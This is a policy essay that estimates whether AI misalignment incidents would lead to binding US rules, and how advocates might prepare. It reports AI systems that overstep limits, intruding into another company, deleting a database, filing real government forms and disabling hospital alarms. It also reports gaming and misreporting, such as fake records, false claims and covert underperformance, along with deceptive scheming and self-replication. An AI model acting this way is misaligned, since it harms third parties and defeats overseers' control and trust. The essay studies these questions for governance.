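The best explanation differs for each outcome. For the surge of attention in Congress, a reasonable division is about 60 per cent for the warnings after the intrusion, 25 per cent for politics and 15 per cent for the warnings alone. These figures are a judgement, and someone who thinks the earlier resignations were too obscure to be a fair comparison would give more weight to the warnings alone. For the failure to pass a law and the choice of a voluntary accord, politics is by far the most likely explanation. The talks collapsed over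 testing, state laws and the calendar, and none of those disputes depended on whether Coxon was right.

### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers could start by collecting every statement members of Congress made on AI risk from July to December and coding whether it mentioned the intrusion, the insiders, both or neither. If most of the statements made after 8 September also cited rogue agents, the intrusion probably helped. If hardly any did, the warnings would seem more powerful on their own. Researchers could also count how many of the members who spoke in September had said nothing in July.

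Drafts and emails would be better evidence of what led to the accord. If White House officials were already negotiating its terms in August, Coxon could at most have sped up the negotiations. If the first draft dates from the middle of September, the warnings are a much more likely cause. The drafts could also show whether the words about unexpected access to computer systems were there from the beginning or a company's lawyers added them later.

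To test the electoral explanation, researchers could compare members of Congress in close races with those in safe seats, controlling for party and previous interest in AI. They could also check whether attention fell after the election on 3 November, and compare the American response with that of officials in London and Brussels, who could read the same posts but faced no midterms.

An experiment could isolate the combination. Researchers would randomly divide people into four groups and show them an insider's warning, an account of an intrusion, both or neither. They would then measure support for mandatory testing of AI models:

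extra effect of the combination = (both − intrusion only) − (warning only − neither)

As an invented example, suppose support was 50 per cent among people who read about neither the warning nor the intrusion, 54 per cent with the warning alone, 56 per cent with the intrusion alone and 70 per cent with both. The warning would then add 14 points among people who had read about the intrusion but only 4 among the others, an extra effect of 10 points. The real events are now too well known for a clean test, so the researchers would need to invent a company and an incident. They would also be measuring ordinary people's opinions. Legislators and their staff are fewer and harder to recruit, and they face pressure from party leaders that the experiment would leave out.

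## Estimating the effect of plausible future incidents

Researchers may need years to explain the events of 2026, but anyone assessing the next AI incident will need an estimate within days. The base rate of about 20 per cent is only a starting point because it covers all binding rules, not just those on misalignment.

### Three probabilities

The simplest method multiplies three probabilities:

chance of a binding rule on misalignment = N × B × R

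- **N (notice)** is the chance that the public and officials widely notice the incident and learn that an AI system played a part.
- **B (blame)** is the chance, if they notice, that officials mainly blame the model's own conduct. They might instead blame a criminal, a careless user or weak security.
- **R (rule)** is the chance, if officials blame the model's conduct, that a binding rule on such conduct follows within two years.

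A federal rule counts here only if it would have come much later or not at all without the incident, since Congress might pass an AI law in 2027 even if nothing else goes wrong. State laws don't count, though a state could easily act first.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. R, for example, applies only once officials accept that a model did harm nobody asked for. An AI law is much more likely in that situation than in general, so basing R on the general likelihood of a law would make it too low.

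### One case with numbers

Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses AI agents to clear a backlog of computer faults. The alarms on patients' monitors keep generating new fault reports, so the agents switch the alarms off, and five patients die overnight. Nobody told the agents to touch the alarms. Before switching them off, the agents had written in their logs that only a nurse was allowed to silence the alarms.

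The probability of notice is high, perhaps 0.9, because sudden deaths in an American hospital would be national news and the hospital knows it was using agents. The probability of blame is lower, perhaps 0.4. The logs are evidence of misalignment, but the developer will reply that the hospital gave the agents access to the alarms and that staff failed to check on the patients. In the experiment on semi-automated cars, people blamed the machine less when a human had also made a mistake.

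For R, 0.3 seems reasonable. It is above the base rate because there are identifiable victims and members of Congress have already written bills. It is not far above because the president opposes regulation and can veto a statute. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108, or about 11 per cent.

Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the result, but some factors could plausibly change more than others. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

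| Factor | Plausible values | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.7 to 0.98 | 8% | 12% |
| Blame | 0.15 to 0.7 | 4% | 19% |
| Rule | 0.1 to 0.5 | 4% | 18% |

Blame matters most in this case, slightly more than the chance of a rule. Notice hardly matters because it is already close to its maximum. For an incident inside a laboratory, notice might be 0.2 and would then have the most room to rise.

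The estimate ranges from 1 per cent with all three factors at their low values to 34 per cent with all three at their high values. The factors are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction, so a range of about 4 to 20 per cent is more sensible.

The factors can still be correlated, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is an even chance that investigators will publish the agents' logs, whose clear evidence would make both blame and a rule more likely. If they publish, the chance of blame is 0.7 and the chance of a rule is 0.5. If they don't, both are 0.1. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the overall chance is now 31.5 per cent with the logs and 0.9 per cent without them, which averages about 16 per cent instead of 11.

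### What raises or lowers each factor

| Circumstance | Notice | Blame on the model | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Much higher | Could go either way | Higher |
| Domestic victims | Higher | Little effect | Higher |
| Suddenness | Higher | Little effect | Slightly higher |
| Fast attribution | Higher | Much higher, if the evidence points to the model | Higher |
| Repetition | Higher | Much higher, if people see the connection | Higher |
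| A ready remedy | Little effect | Slightly higher | Much higher |
| A sponsor | Slightly higher | Higher | Much higher |
| Opposition | Little effect | Lower | Much lower |
| Competing news | Lower | Little effect | Lower |

Deaths have an uncertain effect on blame because they bring in police, insurers and lawyers, who look for a responsible person or company. A developer facing lawsuits also has more reason to blame someone else.

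After an ambiguous incident, many voters will probably assume that someone misused AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were "much more worried" about humans using AI to harm others.

Voters do not seem to be the main obstacle to a rule. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who think so at 64 per cent, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. All three surveys came out after the September warnings, so they can't show whether the warnings or the July intrusion changed anyone's mind.

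Remedies are much readier than they were in the summer. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September, but most bills never get a vote. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identified three serious proposals on frontier AI by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand:

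- **The FRONTIER Act**, in a version revised by Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
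- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which describes the attack on Hugging Face well. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development. If Congress passed it a year after an incident, the incident would count as having led to a binding rule, but most of the duties would begin two and a half years after the incident.

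The White House remains the main source of opposition. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This obstacle ends when a new president takes office in January 2029, and the two-year period after an incident in the summer of 2027 would include that president's first months.

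Other AI news can compete with an AI safety incident for attention. In the week those proposals appeared, members of both parties were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of his company's chips to China. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats control Congress. The committees and reporters who would handle an AI safety incident may be busy with Nvidia. But the scandal makes politicians more willing to confront a large technology company, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that Democrats plan to pursue both subjects.

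### Checking the method against July and September 2026

For the July intrusion into Hugging Face, reasonable values are 0.9 for notice, 0.35 for blame and 0.15 for a rule, because Republican leaders controlled Congress and an election was near. Multiplied together, these give about a 5 per cent chance of a binding federal rule. For the insiders' warnings in September, the corresponding values are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1, which give about 3 per cent. Neither incident had led to such a rule by early December, which is consistent with these low estimates.

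This is a weak test, because the values were set with hindsight and the two-year periods have barely begun. The absence of a rule so far hardly favours the estimate of 5 per cent for the July intrusion over a rival estimate of, say, 30 per cent. If the probability were spread evenly over two years, the chance of seeing no rule in the first four and a half months would be 99 per cent under the first estimate and 94 per cent under the second.

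The steps between notice and a law are more informative, and they reveal four faults.

**Officials can blame several things at once.** *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that responded to an "unprecedented" cyber incident but dealt with systems pursuing unintended goals. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) interpreted the senators' questions as a sign of growing concern that AI could escape human control. Josh Hawley combined the two ideas, calling the company's leadership decisions "reckless" and using the warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

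Hawley's later bill on liability for AI agents would count as a rule on misalignment, even though he mainly blamed the company. The formula therefore needs a second route:

chance of a binding rule on misalignment = N × [B × R + (1 − B) × S]

S is the chance of a rule that covers the model's conduct when officials mainly blame something else. If S is 0.05 in the hospital case, the estimate rises from 11 per cent to 0.9 × (0.12 + 0.03), or about 14 per cent.

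**Some triggers are not incidents.** Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated the Senate talks on a bipartisan bill, according to reporting cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A forecaster watching only for accidents would have missed it. Blame has little meaning for a warning, because no model had just done anything, so it makes more sense to treat the September warnings as raising the blame and rule factors for the July intrusion than to estimate their effect separately.

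**Voluntary measures score zero.** The formula therefore excludes the White House accord and a presidential order issued in June 2026, before the intrusion. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Congress could later make this compulsory, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect do so.

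**One incident changes the odds for the next.** Within a few months, vague calls for action had become detailed bills. An incident that produces no law can therefore still raise R for the next one. If three separate incidents each had a 10 per cent chance of producing a rule, the chance of getting at least one rule would be 27 per cent. If the chance rose from 10 to 15 and then 20 per cent as bills matured, the chance of at least one would be 39 per cent. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's comparison of policy to a pile of sand better than it fits the idea of a single decisive disaster.

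### How published frameworks compare

Most published frameworks answer a different question, which is how dangerous an AI system's behaviour is. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate;
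- manipulating people;
- deceiving people;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations;
- gradually drifting away from safe behaviour.

The paper then defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen the signs only in studies and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that customers are using, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across several uses. At level 4, incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and correction no longer works. The paper does not say which level applies now.

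The July intrusion is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents took over outside accounts, faked records and harmed another company, which meets many of the conditions for level 4. The definitions join their conditions with "and/or", so it is unclear how many an incident must meet. An official who wanted to play down the intrusion could therefore cite level 1, while a critic could cite level 4.

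A high score also does not imply a strong political response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said the data could not be restored. They link this behaviour to deception, scheming and self-preservation. However, the company contained the damage, and no new law is known to have followed.

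AI safety researchers who discuss warning shots come closer to predicting the response. They commonly ask whether an event would come early enough to act on, shock people, happen suddenly, and surprise those who had dismissed the danger. They also ask whether people would connect it with AI and turn against further AI development, and whether a remedy would be ready. These conditions overlap heavily with Birkland's and Kingdon's.

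Hostility to further development is the most useful addition, because some incidents can increase demand for AI. For example, a cyberattack could persuade governments to buy AI defences, or an epidemic could persuade them to fund AI for medicine. Such an event could score high on notice and low on R. However, lists of this kind usually cover only whether people blame AI. That is not enough for misalignment, because people can also blame AI for a murder that a human planned with its help.

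The criteria Gomez and colleagues tested for escalating AI incidents serve a third purpose, deciding which incidents need international attention. The criteria leave out intent, which makes sense for an emergency response, but intent is the factor that most affects whether a rule will address misalignment.

The bill that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 also offers a framework, with a very broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario. According to a summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the definition includes a system that acts against human instructions, exceeds its intended scope, changes safety limits without permission or undermines oversight. The hospital agents would easily meet this definition. Such broad wording makes it easier to fit a remedy to whatever incident comes next, but it could also cover many trivial errors.

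### Seven incidents and their likely labels

The table applies the corrected formula to seven plausible incidents. The factors are judgements based on the political situation in December 2026. The ranges allow for errors in these judgements and for correlations between the factors.

| Incident | N | B | R | S | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after agents disrupt a hospital or utility | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 14% | 5–25% |
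| Agents persisting online, no casualties | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 13% | 4–25% |
| Market crash from interacting agents | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 8% | 3–18% |
| Pathogen made by a person with AI help | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 8% | 2–20% |
| Sabotage of safety research inside a company | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 2% | Under 1–7% |
| Deaths from a military system | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% | Under 1–6% |
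| Gradual manipulation of users | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 2% | Under 1–6% |

The gap between the first four and the last three is more reliable than the order within either group. A change of 0.1 in one factor would be enough to reverse the top two.

**Deaths after agents disrupt a hospital or utility.** Officials would probably call this a security failure or a defective product. Health or energy regulators would respond first, along with federal cybersecurity officials. The government would probably limit what agents may control in essential services. Requiring human approval before an agent changes safety equipment would count as a rule on misalignment. If the agents came from outside, officials might suspect a foreign government. The value for blame could then fall to 0.1, which would cut the estimate to about 7 per cent.

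**Agents persisting online without casualties.** Suppose agents copy themselves to rented computers, earn money to pay the rent and reappear whenever someone removes them. Once the developer admits that they are its agents and that nobody is directing them, "loss of control" is the natural label. The FBI and the White House's SI Force would probably respond. The SI Force includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so the matter could reach senior officials quickly. They might seek emergency powers to halt a model or make companies test models before using them internally.

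The effect would depend largely on how long the agents kept running. If the developer removed them within a day, officials might see the episode as an oddity that the company had fixed. If the developer kept trying and failing for weeks, each attempt would bring new coverage. R is low because, without victims, no families would campaign for a law.

**A market crash from interacting agents.** The crash would be labeled a market malfunction, and the SEC and CFTC would respond within days, as they did in 2010. They would probably adopt trading halts or limits on automated orders. Some new binding rule seems more likely than not. A requirement to test how agents behave together before they trade would count as a response to misalignment, but a trading halt would not, because it would make just as much sense if humans had caused the crash.

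Blame is low because each agent might have followed its instructions. It would rise sharply if logs showed that the agents had secretly agreed to move prices.

If **a person made a pathogen with AI help**, officials would rightly call it bioterrorism, because a person set the goal. Public health agencies and the FBI would lead the response. The likely measures are checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA and stricter safeguards on what models will explain. Everyone would notice a serious outbreak, but the estimate for notice is only 0.5 because AI's part in it might never become known. Governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and someone who used a freely downloadable model on their own computer would leave no records with a developer.

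Nearly all of the estimate for this case comes from S. A frightened Congress might pass a broad law on testing frontier models, and such a law could cover loss of control as well as misuse. The original three-factor formula would give an estimate below 1 per cent.

**Sabotage of safety research found inside a company.** This is the clearest case of misalignment among the seven incidents, but the public would probably hear of it, if at all, as a technical problem in a company report. OpenAI's November disclosure of covert underperformance was a milder example. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation might ask to evaluate the model, and California might receive a confidential report, but neither response would create a new rule.

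However, notice could increase quickly. If employees leaked logs of the sabotage, or if a model approved partly on the basis of the sabotaged research later hurt people, notice might reach 0.7. The estimate would then rise to about 9 per cent with no change in the other factors.

**Deaths from a military system.** The deaths would probably be labelled a targeting error or an accident of war. The Defense Department would investigate, perhaps in secret, and the congressional committees that oversee it might hold closed hearings. The department would probably then issue an internal directive on how units use the system, which would place no duty on developers. Congress could add a wider requirement to the annual defence act, but many members would worry about falling behind China. Supporters of military AI could also argue that machines keep soldiers out of danger, so the government might decide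 to build better ones. Deaths of American soldiers would raise notice and R much more than deaths of foreign civilians.

**Gradual manipulation of users.** Officials would probably treat this as a matter of consumer protection or, if the users were young, child safety. The FTC and state attorneys general would respond, and the likely measures are warnings to users and limits on features that encourage dependence. The problem is too gradual to be a focusing event and is hard to detect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. A test on average users would miss this. One named victim with a determined family could change the response, as Sewell Setzer's death did, but would more likely lead to another state law on chatbots than to a federal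 rule on misalignment.

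## Preparing before an incident, and the risk of a bad response

The estimates depended heavily on whether investigators could publish an agent's logs and whether a suitable bill existed. People can arrange both before an incident. But a plan for using an incident helps little unless a limited incident comes before a catastrophic one, and people who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether a limited one will come first.

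### Whether a smaller failure will come first

People who expect warning shots point out that developers replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own can't count on keeping them and might act early, even if it will probably fail. Models' abilities are also uneven, and one that is very good at finding software flaws may be poor at judging whether anyone is watching. Clumsy, visible failures therefore seem likely before a fatal one. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm expects only a handful of policy windows over the next few years and wants advocates to have drafts and relationships ready for them.

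The best argument on the other side is that a system might deceive people. If it wants more power than people would allow it, and understands that developers would retrain it or shut it down after a failed attempt, its best strategy is to behave well until it can succeed. People would then see failures only from systems too weak or too impulsive to wait. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online companion to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, adds that danger need not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI partway to superintelligence would not necessarily cause a proportionally smaller disaster.

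People may also get used to incidents. The writer Gwern, looking back at Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When an incident causes no harm, people can see that as luck or as reassurance. Each incident they survive makes the next one seem more normal.

The warning could also come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that humanity might pass a point of no return without noticing. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a less exotic case, in which a severe pandemic made with AI's help keeps governments fully occupied while AI development barely slows.

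### How the events of 2026 bear on the dispute

The July intrusion by OpenAI's agents shows that at least some misaligned systems fail visibly rather than wait for a better moment to act. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out a whole attack.

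However, the intrusion provides little evidence about a system that would wait. Suppose a well-behaved model and a deceptive model that was waiting would each have a 90% chance of going a year without an incident. A year without an incident would then be no evidence about which one a company had built. Developers also train against the failures they see, which could make their models behave better or hide more.

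The evidence on habituation is more encouraging. In August 2025, *If Anyone Builds It* described humanity's response to earlier signs as "a collective shrug". A year later, officials were reacting to much smaller events than the July intrusion. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic disclosed this and other incidents in October. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately.

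That demand showed some concern, but it was easy to make, and the incidents had involved government systems. Officials may care much less about such reports after seeing dozens of them.

No incident can settle the argument about timing, because nobody knows where the point of no return is. But the two sides disagree more about prediction than about preparation. If Anyone Builds It also argues for preparing now, and mainly objects to waiting. A rough calculation supports both preparing and not waiting for an incident. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a clear incident in time, and preparation would raise the chance of a good rule afterwards from 10 to 30 per cent. Preparation then adds 10 percentage points overall, but nothing in the half of cases where no incident comes. The best preparations are therefore those that would also be useful in a year without incidents, such as keeping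 good logs.

### Six preparations, roughly in order

The first step is to **agree on terms for the cause** of an incident, because reports, investigations and laws all need them. Without agreed terms, each group picks the description that suits it, as happened in July. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

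The best attempt so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued in October 2026. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take, and those actions compromise limits that the operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. An agent that obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page would not count. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. Incidents during tests also count, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves in doubt.

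The definition would cover both the July intrusion and the hypothetical pharmacy agent that raised its own spending limit. But it doesn't separate misalignment from malfunction, because an agent that breaches a limit by mistake has also acted without instructions. Investigators would still have to find out whether the agent recognised the limit.

**A named authority** has to receive reports and act on them. Federal planning began before the intrusion. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), slides from a government workshop that May, traced this planning to the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users as something to clarify.

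By mid-October the SI Force had put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, while the guidance offered channels for reporting to three other agencies. If a developer notified all of them, each could assume that another was investigating. Congress has given none of them the power to halt a company's internal tests. An authority without a statute behind it may not last, either. gabsherm lists the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks, among the advisory bodies that have gone dormant or been dissolved.

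**Incident and near-miss reporting** gives officials information they can use to exercise that authority. Without it, they learn only of failures that a victim notices or a company chooses to reveal. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every frontier developer how often its internal agents exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those events it disclosed to anyone.

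Reporting deadlines alone won't fix slow detection. According to Hoefer, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that started when the company discovered the problem would not have affected most of the delay. This is partly why *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that developers build their own reporting rules and internal "circuit-breakers". It argues that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to be able to contain a truly adversarial system early. OpenAI said in August that it now expects staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false.

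*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a checklist for judging a country's system:

- an official channel for reports;
- a legal duty to use it;
- explicit coverage of near misses;
- formal arrangements for sharing information;
- published records of specific cases;
- an official response to incidents in public databases.

The United States is probably weakest on near misses. The October guidance defines them but is voluntary, and the state laws that impose duties mostly apply only when actual harm has occurred.

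Companies also have a reason to stay silent. A candid report helps engineers prevent the next incident, but Hoefer points out that it can also show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the SI Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Narrow protection, like the kind pilots get for prompt reports, could encourage honesty, but broad protection could let a company escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting it.

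**Investigators with access to logs** can confirm what happened in a reported incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack on its own systems from a record of more than 17,000 events. But Hugging Face could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, which OpenAI held. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

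*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay by the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system killing intensive-care patients in several hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time an investigation finds the cause, much of the public has lost interest. A standing investigation team, like aviation's, would have to agree on access to logs before an incident, because a company facing lawsuits has a strong incentive to bargain over that access.

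A remedy drafted before an incident can go to legislators while they are paying attention. If no neutral party has drafted one, legislators will use one from a party that isn't neutral. A related bill was already before the House in July, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

 

That bill, introduced on 25 June, would make developers report what their models can do, which is different from reporting what an agent did without instructions. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Even if a developer's proposal is sound, legislators need another one to compare it with.

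A useful draft on misalignment could be short. It might require developers to report control incidents and near misses, give investigators the right to see the logs, and bar a developer from resuming work after an incident until it shows that its training no longer rewards the behaviour involved.

**Contacts in both parties** come last in this list only because they need something to discuss. They take the longest to build, so the work should start at once. Without them, a bill becomes one party's cause or stalls, as the Senate talks did in September. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus on 19 November. They plan to hold briefings with developers, independent experts and officials soon after major incidents, but they can't vote in the Senate.

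### Responses that miss the problem

A large shock, such as a serious AI incident, does not guarantee a sensible policy response. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and scientists still dispute whether it came from a laboratory. Yet *If Anyone Builds It* observes that research making viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted, and that the subject may have become harder to address because it became more partisan.

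The simplest bad response is to punish a culprit and stop there. Firing the testing partner involved in Anthropic's July incidents would be satisfying and might be fair, but the model would still hack outside companies when it could.

Governments could also require better security without addressing alignment. The October guidance leans this way. Its ten headings cover technical controls, monitoring, evidence, shutdown, containment and notification, but none covers how developers train their models. A company could follow all ten and keep rewarding agents for probing the limits of their tests. OpenAI's plans go further, since they include rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Security still deserves priority in the first weeks because companies can improve it faster, but governments should not treat it as the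 whole remedy.

Restrictions can fall on the wrong models. An unreleased research model drove most of the July intrusion, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed it. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the government's voluntary framework to models that companies use internally. They also note that safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's defenders. Tighter limits on what the public can ask about hacking might have hindered the defenders more.

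Secrecy is a more tempting error because some of it is necessary: nobody should publish instructions for repeating an attack. But in August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were developing secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. If the Pentagon's reporting process keeps most cases confidential, other developers will learn less from them and voters will learn nothing. Publishing the cause and type of failure, but not the technical method, would avoid most of the danger.

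The worst response to an incident might be a faster military AI race. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that an estimated 80,000 US personnel already use Maven, a military AI system, and that language models made its targeting about five times faster. A defence ministry that reads about AI agents breaking into several companies may want similar agents as weapons. If rival governments build them in response, there will be more systems that could cause another incident.

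### The Iraq war and the faction with a plan

If Anyone Builds It uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to argue that a shock empowers people who already have a plan. The attacks of September 11, 2001 came from a group based mainly in Afghanistan, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and the attacks gave them the opportunity. By analogy, prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster to get superintelligence banned, even if a much weaker system caused the disaster.

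The history supports part of this. Congress had made regime change in Iraq official policy in 1998, so the goal predated the attacks. But besides a plan, its supporters had senior posts in the White House and the Pentagon and command of an army that could carry it out. Even so, they needed 18 months of argument, much of it about weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Many other groups had plans in 2001, but people remember the one that succeeded. Drawing a lesson from that one alone is the same error as studying only the disasters that led to laws.

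gabsherm's examples point the same way. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal, and the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act had been waiting for support before the 2001 attacks. In these cases, as in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the successful text came through relationships inside government.

A better version of the claim is that a shock empowers a faction that has both a plan and the authority to carry it out. The events of September 2026 fit this. Senators with an unfinished bill got nothing, and Bernie Sanders got no closer to banning superintelligence. The White House, which preferred voluntary measures and could arrange them without Congress, got its accord. Advocates who rely on the Iraq example should therefore spend at least as much effort on finding allies in office as on drafting.

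The invasion of Iraq did not address the cause of the September 11 attacks, and it lost support as its justification collapsed. If politicians won a ban by misdescribing an AI incident, the ban could lose support in the same way once the logs became public.

### Whether preparing to use a crisis is manipulative

Some people find this approach distasteful. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it callous to hope for a disaster because it might make campaigning easier. A reader replied that advocates can hope for "windows of opportunity" instead, meaning any moment when the public and policymakers are unusually attentive. That answers the objection to hoping for deaths, but not the charge that the approach is manipulative.

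One objection to preparing a bill and holding it until an incident is that this exploits frightened people, who scrutinise proposals badly. The objection has some merit, and Romano made a similar one about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Advocates who expect to benefit from incidents may also exaggerate weak evidence, and if they do so often enough, people will stop listening. An employee who knew of a near miss might even be tempted to wait for a more dramatic incident.

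Legislators will act in a crisis whether or not anyone has prepared carefully. If no one has, they will choose from whatever lobbyists and agencies have ready, with no time to examine it. Publishing a proposal a year early does not take advantage of panic, because it gives opponents a calm year to find the proposal's faults.

This reply works only for people who prepare openly and describe the incident honestly. They could publish their drafts before any incident, say which kinds of incident would not support those drafts, and correct themselves if investigators find a different cause. A review date in the law would let everyone reconsider it after the fear had passed. The reply does not defend an advocate who would demand the same misalignment law after a terrorist attack as after an agent's escape. The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to judge. Drafting it before the intrusion became public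 was ordinary preparation, but its sponsors then presented it as a response to the intrusion, which it might not cover.
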